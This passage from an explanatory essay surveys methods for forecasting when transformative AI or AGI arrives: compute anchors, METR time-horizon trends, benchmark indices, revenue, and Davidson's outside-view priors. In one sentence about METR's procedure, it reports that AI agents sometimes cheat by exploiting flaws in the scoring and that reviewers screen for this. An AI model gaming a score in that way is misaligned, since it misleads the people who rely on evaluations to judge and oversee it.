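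This estimate is an upper bound, because a machine can be excellent at a task without seeming human. A program can beat everyone at Go while playing moves that no person would choose. Epoch AI therefore shifts its estimates down towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run when it built its forecasting model, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

According to Barnett and Besiroglu, the Direct Approach has an advantage over Bio Anchors because researchers can test it on easier tasks, whereas Bio Anchors predicts only the end point. For example, they could calculate the compute needed for expert chess and compare it with what developers used. However, the Direct Approach also relies on guesses. Epoch AI polled its own staff to decide how slow human judges are and how long a convincing text must be, and the scaling law has to hold far beyond the largest models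 anyone had trained. The method also bounds only the compute needed to match human experts and gives no figure for surpassing them. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the first version of Epoch AI's model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. After several revisions, including assumptions of faster growth in investment and algorithmic efficiency, the median was 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030. Epoch AI says these figures reflect what current trends imply, not its overall view.

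### Can a brain tell us anything about an unknown algorithm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the method fails at its first step. The date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about algorithms, and how much compute a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only available compute follows a steady trend. In 1988, Moravec used that trend to predict human-level AI in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around 2010.

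The brain may also be a poor guide to how much computing power an AI needs. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a great many things at once, whereas a fast chip could take fewer steps in sequence. One commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* added that an animal can hardly get more experience without living longer. Evolution may have compensated with a bigger brain than an AI would need, since developers can give an AI more data.

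Defenders of Bio Anchors can accept most of this and reply that the model gives an upper bound on the date. If brute-force training would work with 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and a developer can afford that much by 2052, then somebody should have transformative AI by about 2052, by this route or a cheaper one. Any cheaper route the model overlooks could only make the date earlier.

The reply depends on brute force working at that scale. Yudkowsky doubted it, and suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would stop improving at about the level people expected of GPT-4. He was too pessimistic about scaling. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced them. This supports the defenders, but an upper bound of 2052 is also compatible with arrival in 2030. Cotra had treated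 the model's output as a rough central estimate because she expected overlooked obstacles to offset overlooked shortcuts. A central estimate, unlike a bound, has to be close to the true date.

Some critics question whether even the highest anchor is a safe upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the figure covers our ancestors' nervous systems but not their environment, which a developer who copied evolution would also have to simulate. One reply is that the AI could play simple games for an extremely long time, since such games would take little computing power to simulate.

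Others object to the way Cotra combined the anchors. Alexander defends the average because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using the medium-horizon anchor alone hardly changes the date. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply from the same year, says that averaging helps only if the process that produced the estimates is sound. If a method produces an absurd estimate, we have reason to distrust its more ordinary-looking ones too. This seems right as a criticism of the model's apparent precision, but it shows only that the other anchors don't support the middle one, not that the middle one is wrong.

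David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a more specific weakness, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based largely on comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so the only number meant to describe the state of algorithms in 2020 contained almost no information about it. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint.

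### Which input was wrong

The largest error in Bio Anchors was on the supply side, in its forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander used a 2025 review by John Crox to compare the model's inputs with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but did not account for longer training runs. Cotra also expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200% a year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000.

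Cotra said this was the input she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 68% a year, which Cotra lowered because progress might be slower on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, the benchmark was easy and researchers had already found most of the big savings on it, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. Measured rates are also uncertain. For example, if the developers with the best algorithms also tend to use the most compute, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their success.

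Altogether, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander puts GPT-3's training at about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Getting from the first figure to the second takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth, which gives 2041, and 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2031. (Cotra's median was later than 2041 because the full model also includes higher anchors and ceilings on growth.) Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson and got 2030.

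Faster growth also makes the argument about brains less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is a difference of 23 years at the old growth rate and less than 13 years at the new one. An error in the growth rate, however, affects every year of the projection.

Training compute may now be a worse guide to ability than it was in 2020. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* notes that GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of the improvement came from letting models reason longer before they answer, which uses compute after training. The article regards this as the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had said would undermine the forecasting model. A commenter it quotes replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person,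 so it cannot replace growth in training compute for long.

Cotra's own median for transformative AI had moved to 2040 by 2022, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project still projects effective compute, but it now estimates how much is required from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, and no longer needs an estimate of the brain's computing power.

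### Limits on chips, power and money

No one expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year indefinitely. Engineers have often predicted the end of progress in chips, and Moravec described two such episodes. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that components three micrometres across were near the smallest possible size, and in 1996 similar warnings appeared in scientific magazines and national newspapers. Solutions to the first crisis had existed in research laboratories for years, and the industry put enormous resources into developing them once it needed them. Attention can therefore push back a physical limit, at least while there are untried ideas to fund.

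The cost of chip factories may also limit how fast computing gets cheaper. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* applies Rock's law, the observation that this cost doubles about every four years. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion a year and was doubling about every 25 years. If both trends continued, a new factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Factory costs would have to grow about six times more slowly to stay a constant share of the economy. If computing gets cheaper because factories get more expensive, its price, which now halves every three and a half years, might then take about twenty years to halve.

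Spending on training could reach a ceiling much sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and 1% of world output that year was about $1.2 trillion. If the cost of the largest run tripled every year, it would reach 1% of world output in about nine years, or around 2032. If it doubled every year, this would take 14 years. Epoch AI puts the ceiling between about 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. At 0.01%, annual tripling would have to stop after about five years, and investors may refuse to fund it well before then.

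Electricity is a separate constraint because the energy efficiency of chips improves much more slowly than compute has been growing. Suppose physical compute for the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year, chips do 1.4 times as much calculation per unit of electricity each year, and runs stay the same length. The power needed then rises about 2.6-fold a year. A run that draws 100 megawatts today would need about 11 gigawatts in five years, the output of roughly eleven large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a run over several sites or make it last longer, but somebody still has to build the power stations and connect them.

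Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in compute will probably start to slow around 2029. A slowdown would lengthen the later part of a timeline much more than the earlier part. At recent rates, effective compute grows by an order of magnitude in about a year. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, the same gain would take just over two years. It would probably take even longer, because researchers use compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would slow too. A developer still four orders of magnitude short when the growth stopped would need more than eight years to make up the difference, instead of four.

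## What do trends in measured ability imply?

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much compute a given ability requires. They can avoid that guess by testing what AI systems can do, plotting the results by date and extending the line. This requires a scale on which progress has been fairly steady, and a point on it that represents the target. Several scales show steady progress, but placing superintelligence on any of them is much harder.

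### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used scale is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). "Length" means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the AI can work unattended. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

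A task's length is a useful measure of its difficulty because AI agents had more trouble stringing many steps together than completing any single step. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a task took experts strongly predicted whether an AI would complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates.

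An AI then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

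GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months (roughly 105 days), or tenfold growth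 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months (roughly 123 days).

The apparent speed-up depends partly on which tasks METR chose. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

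Uncertainty in the human times has a fairly small effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody had completed. None of these adjustments changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the faster pace. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

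Multiplying human time by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the same 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the choice of scale probably accounts for some of the rapid growth measured in those years. It does not explain the growth since then, because above half an hour difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

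### A month of work

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This was near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

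A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings from 16 hours. That would take about one year if each doubling takes 105 days, giving a date of March 2027, or two years if each takes seven months, giving March 2028. The starting point is also uncertain. With the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the time needed at the faster pace ranges from fifteen months down to five and a half.

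*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, using some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A month of work is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate, counting from the date of the update, models would reach it in the middle of 2027. That is a few months later than the March measurement implied at the faster pace, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown because the two measurements used different task suites.

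METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It does not fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no levelling. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The past trend therefore contains very little information about when growth will stop.

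Some people expect the line to bend upwards. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports the common argument that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One reader objected that junior programmers can complete a multiweek feature but are not as good as senior ones at guiding a project for years. The objection seems right about people, but junior programmers may be worse because they lack experience, which a developer might be able to give an AI much faster.

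Others expect progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Companies could increase this kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but not once it used a large share. The essay's best guess was that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not begun by then, at least on METR's tasks.

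Extrapolating the trend also assumes continued attention to the field. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding that compute and time horizons have both historically grown by three to four times a year, so extending the line assumes that investors will keep paying for that growth in compute or that researchers will find a substitute. Companies have also chosen what to improve, so the trend on a coding test partly reflects how much they want AI that can code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted and where a computer can check the answers.

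### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and any single one may reflect a narrow skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 of them. Simply averaging the scores would not work, because models have taken different tests and 20% on a hard test can be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. The index instead assigns a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness s to each benchmark, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

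expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose that s is 0.2 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on the easier one and 2% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 145 should score 73% and 5%. The easier test shows this improvement more clearly, but the harder test would better show improvement in much stronger models. The index uses results from models that have taken both tests to place the tests on one scale, which can continue after the older test has become useless. The scale's numbers are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Todd notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, serves as a reference point at 130.

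The ECI has also risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. (Anthropic's own version has roughly doubled its pace again since October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).) This is some support for the speed-up in time horizons, though the two measures share many of the same models and skills.

The ECI has a serious disadvantage for forecasting a date, because nobody knows what score a superhuman AI researcher would get, let alone a superintelligence. A time horizon at least refers to something familiar, such as a month's work. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but no one has shown that five ECI points, or one doubling of the time horizon, is the same amount of improvement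 anywhere on its scale. This undermines statements such as "AI is improving exponentially". It is less damaging to a forecast that AI will pass a particular test by a particular date, because such a forecast needs only a regular trend.

### Freelance projects and revenue

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had done for pay, and measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

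A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in the middle of 2028. But percentages usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly near the bottom and the top. If this one does, the odds of success are a better guide. They rose from about 1:39 to 7:10, a 27-fold increase in thirteen months, and another increase of that size would bring the score to 95% by the end of 2027. Both projections depend heavily on one model, the best performer, whose result is the latest point. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, roughly half that model's score.

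A score of 95% on freelance projects would still not mean that AI could automate 95% of remote jobs, which is one of the AI Futures Project's tests for top-expert-dominating AI. Permanent employees have to do more than follow a brief and deliver the result. They also have to remember what a client disliked last year and notice when nobody has ordered a part they need.

Revenue covers all the work that customers will pay for, including work that nobody has made into a test. Todd prefers it to most benchmarks because it is hard to game. In Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. If these companies earned $100 billion a year, their revenue would have to grow a hundredfold to reach $10 trillion, about 8% of world output, which we could take as a sign that AI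 was doing a large share of the world's work. That growth would take four years at the 2024 rate, three at the 2025 rate and a little over two at the 2026 rate.

The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even when no company's own growth rate does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company with $3 billion grows 3.5-fold each year and one with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Once the faster-growing company has most of the market, it may keep its pace, or it may slow down because it has few customers left to take from its rival.

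Revenue also reflects both ability and attention. A firm may buy AI because it saves money, or because its directors have read that competitors are buying it. Revenue can understate ability too, because competition may force AI companies to charge much less than their systems are worth, and a company that has run out of chips cannot sell more. Revenue is probably a good check on whether benchmark gains have any practical value, but a poor way to estimate when AI reaches a particular level of ability.

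### From tests to work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, whereas an experienced employee can draw on years of conversations and familiarity with the code. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Still, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out, people who share METR's chart often take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

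The difference shows up even in programming. METR's *Notes* include a test in which software maintainers reviewed code written by AI agents that had passed the automatic checks. They would have rejected about half of it. The checks show that a change works, but maintainers also care whether the next programmer can understand it.

Models showed a similar weakness on the new open-ended tasks in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

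Companies have begun to publish results from their own use of AI agents. When OpenAI staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours, about a sixteenth of the one-working-week horizon reported for METR's tasks. The gap is four doublings, or fourteen months at the faster pace.

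The gap is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these internal results with METR-style horizons inferred from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve minutes. Naam also found that the internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it, because the horizon on real work will keep falling further behind.

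The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, while METR checks that its tasks have solutions. Researchers might also give agents vaguer instructions than they would give a colleague, and keep the easy parts for themselves or never record them. The METR-style figures are inferred, not measured directly. None of this seems enough to explain a factor of 133. However, the record covers only June to October, which is too short to establish a growth rate.

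Other tests of work give very different scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance that was released in the same month as the 41.3% result on freelance projects. A score depends on how hard the designers made the test, so changes over time are more informative. However, the tests closest to real work are mostly too new to have a trend.

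Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer measures further progress. Test questions also leak into the text that developers use for training, so a model may give a correct answer without being able to work it out. Test designers then write harder questions, usually ones that current models fail. Scores on the new questions start low and climb quickly, which can look like a sudden gain in ability but is partly a result of how the designers chose the questions.

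### How long, and how reliably?

Even if METR's trend held for all work, a forecaster would still have to choose a target horizon and success rate. An AI that fails half the time is useful when failures do little harm and a person can quickly check the result, but it would be little use for running a power station.

Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. If METR's curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 13 minutes at 90% and eight seconds at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the estimate. The eight-second figure is therefore an extrapolation rather than a reliable measurement, but it shows how much a horizon can depend on the required success rate.

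METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. But some readers of *METR Time Horizons* think the 80% horizon returned to its older, slower growth after o3 while the 50% horizon kept its faster pace. One suggests that measurement noise has inflated the recent 50% figures.

The table extends both trends from these starting points.

| Target | Starting point | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
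|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours), 50% success | 16 hours, March 2026 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 16 hours, March 2026 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours), 50% success | 16 hours, March 2026 | Early 2029 | March 2032 |
| One month of work, 80% success | 1 hour, February 2026 | April 2028 | June 2030 |

The choice of target moves the estimated date about as much as the choice of trend. Even a written definition of the target does not always settle whether it has been reached. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including ones that take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% result on tasks of two to four hours came two months later. Both can be true because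 the definition does not include a success rate.

The dates in the table are also for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An area whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one. HLMI requires the ability to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest area, not on programming.

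The time-horizon scale may be unable to measure superintelligence. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so one could define an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops below theirs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that such a horizon could become infinite at a finite date. This would happen if the AI started ahead and its success rate fell no faster than people's as tasks got longer. An infinite horizon would mean only that, on tasks like METR's, the AI was at least as good as the people METR hired. The chart couldn't show how far the AI surpassed them, because a problem that nobody has solved has no human completion time.

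## What does history suggest when no trend is trusted?

Forecasts based on computing power or test scores assume that a trend will continue. Someone who trusts none of those trends can still ask how long people have taken to solve comparable problems. Forecasters call this the outside view, which means estimating from similar cases and setting aside the details of the case at hand.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Once a year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much compute they use and whether anyone has built AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. They hear nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a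 given year.

### Laplace's rule and its repair

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

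The same rule applies to a run of failures. After n years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years by the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

This is too high, because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. It would have given the founders of AI a 91% chance of building AGI within a decade. The answer also depends on how we divide time. If we count each month as an attempt, instead of each year, the chance for that first decade rises to 99%.

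Davidson's repair is to replace the 50% with a chosen first-trial probability, p:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson prefers a value of about 1/300, which means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. By 2026, 70 years have passed without success, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is therefore about 2.6%.

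Seventy years of failure to build AGI have lowered its estimated annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because anyone who expected the project to take centuries should not be surprised that it is unfinished after 70 years. The common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long is therefore weak. The failure should mainly change the estimates of people who began as optimists, since an initial annual chance of 1/10 would have fallen to 1/80. A person who has only this kind of evidence and thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next decade must have expected from the start that it would take many centuries.

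The starting date could also be wrong. People have tried to automate their work for thousands of years, and if every year since 5000 BC counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, whatever the value of p. But very little was invented in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years. If p is 1/100, including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 5.0%.

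### Counting effort instead of years

If a year in ancient Egypt should count for less than a year in the 1990s, then 1975 should probably count for less than 2025, when far more people were working on AI. Davidson therefore tried two other ways of counting, both based on effort instead of calendar years.

On the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. Davidson uses percentages partly because extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and partly because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI will take. If each researcher-year were a trial, most of the probability in a fast-growing field would fall within a period of about twenty years, which is far more precise than our knowledge justifies.

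This clock requires a separate first-trial probability. Davidson assumed that the original 1/300 a year describes a typical field, in which the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, as it did across American research and development between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field.

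We can now calculate the effect of attention. Suppose the number of AI researchers has been growing by 11% a year and keeps growing at that rate for ten years from 2026. The total number of researcher-years then grows 2.8-fold, which gives about 105 trials and a 5.0% chance of AGI in those ten years. If the number of researchers stops growing, the decade contains 72 trials and the chance is 3.5%. If nine in ten researchers leave at the start, it contains ten trials and the chance is 0.5%. The calendar clock gives 2.6% in all three cases.

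On the other clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson had to guess how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings, over seven years in which the total number of researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The forecast also depends on future spending. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, which was almost certainly too low, since the largest run of 2023 had already cost more than half of that.

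The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as they stood in 2021.

| Clock | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Using compute instead of calendar time almost quadruples the central estimate, though some of the increase comes from a change in the starting date. Davidson's central compute figure gives half the weight to a starting date when researchers could first afford roughly as much computing power as a brain has. With a 1956 start, the figure is 12%. A later start raises the estimate because it leaves out decades of failure, which seems reasonable if nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1970.

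Davidson gave the three clocks equal weight, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical settings gave 1% and 5%, and more aggressive ones 18% and 35%.

Measuring time by research effort seems better than counting calendar years, which gives each year the same chance of success whether the field is booming or researchers are leaving en masse. But measuring by effort can count growth twice. If someone chose 1/300 while thinking of fields that had also grown very fast, that number already allows for the growth.

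The researcher clock also gives odd results when a field stops growing. A constant number of researchers adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the total each year, so trials become rare. Davidson calculated that if AI research grew by about 13% a year for its first 150 years and then stayed the same size, there would be a 28% chance that AGI still hadn't arrived after 1.2 million years. This seems far too pessimistic about a million years of steady work, and suggests that the clock is useful for decades but not for the very long run.

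A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used attention differently. Near the end of the wait for AI, many more people wonder when it will arrive than at the beginning. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, the typical one lives just one doubling time before then, so anyone reading about the subject now should expect to be close to AI's arrival. The argument's weak point is its assumption that interest grows until AI arrives. Interest can also peak and fade after a failure, and then the typical interested person lives near that peak.

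### Which cases are comparable?

The choice of p matters more than the choice of clock, and p depends on what we compare AGI with. Davidson used four comparisons and considered all of them fairly weak.

The most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out every field that is still trying or has given up, so the typical wait must be longer. Davidson's conservative reading is a 25% chance of success in the first century, which gives the p of 1/300. An optimistic reading is an even chance in the first 50 years, which gives 1/50.

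Long-standing mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. However, Davidson thought this was the least informative comparison, because proving a theorem is very different from building AGI. The figure also describes conjectures that people worked on with little help from AI.

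The remaining two comparisons give upper limits on p. For the first, Davidson counted perhaps two developments in history that changed work and society as much as AGI might. After an adjustment for the faster pace of modern technology, that count suggests a p below 1/130. The second comparison checks for absurd results. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, and the same method applied to each predicts a revolution every few years, p is too high. Davidson put this limit at about 1/100.

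With the calendar clock, these values give the following chances of AGI in the ten years from 2026.

| Comparison | p | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative developments, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Goals of scientific fields, lowest defensible | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

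Davidson's reviewers suggested other cases, including hard business problems, the time from Babbage's designs to Turing's computers, and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold. People will choose a high p if they have the atomic bomb in mind and a tiny one if they have alchemy in mind. Historical evidence can't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what kind of problem AGI is. Davidson used several comparisons and let no single one dominate. That protects against a badly chosen case, but the weights are still a matter of judgment.

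The method also can't distinguish well between AGI and superintelligence. Superintelligence is harder and should have a lower p, but no historical record shows how much lower. The percentages above are therefore probably too high for superintelligence.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejected the whole set-up, arguing that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and cannot have a sensible probability, which makes the result "useless". It is unrealistic to treat AGI as a lottery that researchers could have won in 1957. Davidson therefore tested a version in which researchers have to solve several separate problems, so that success is very unlikely in the early decades. When he kept the chance for the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred. The results depend much more on p than on the lottery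 assumption.

### When has growth sped up before?

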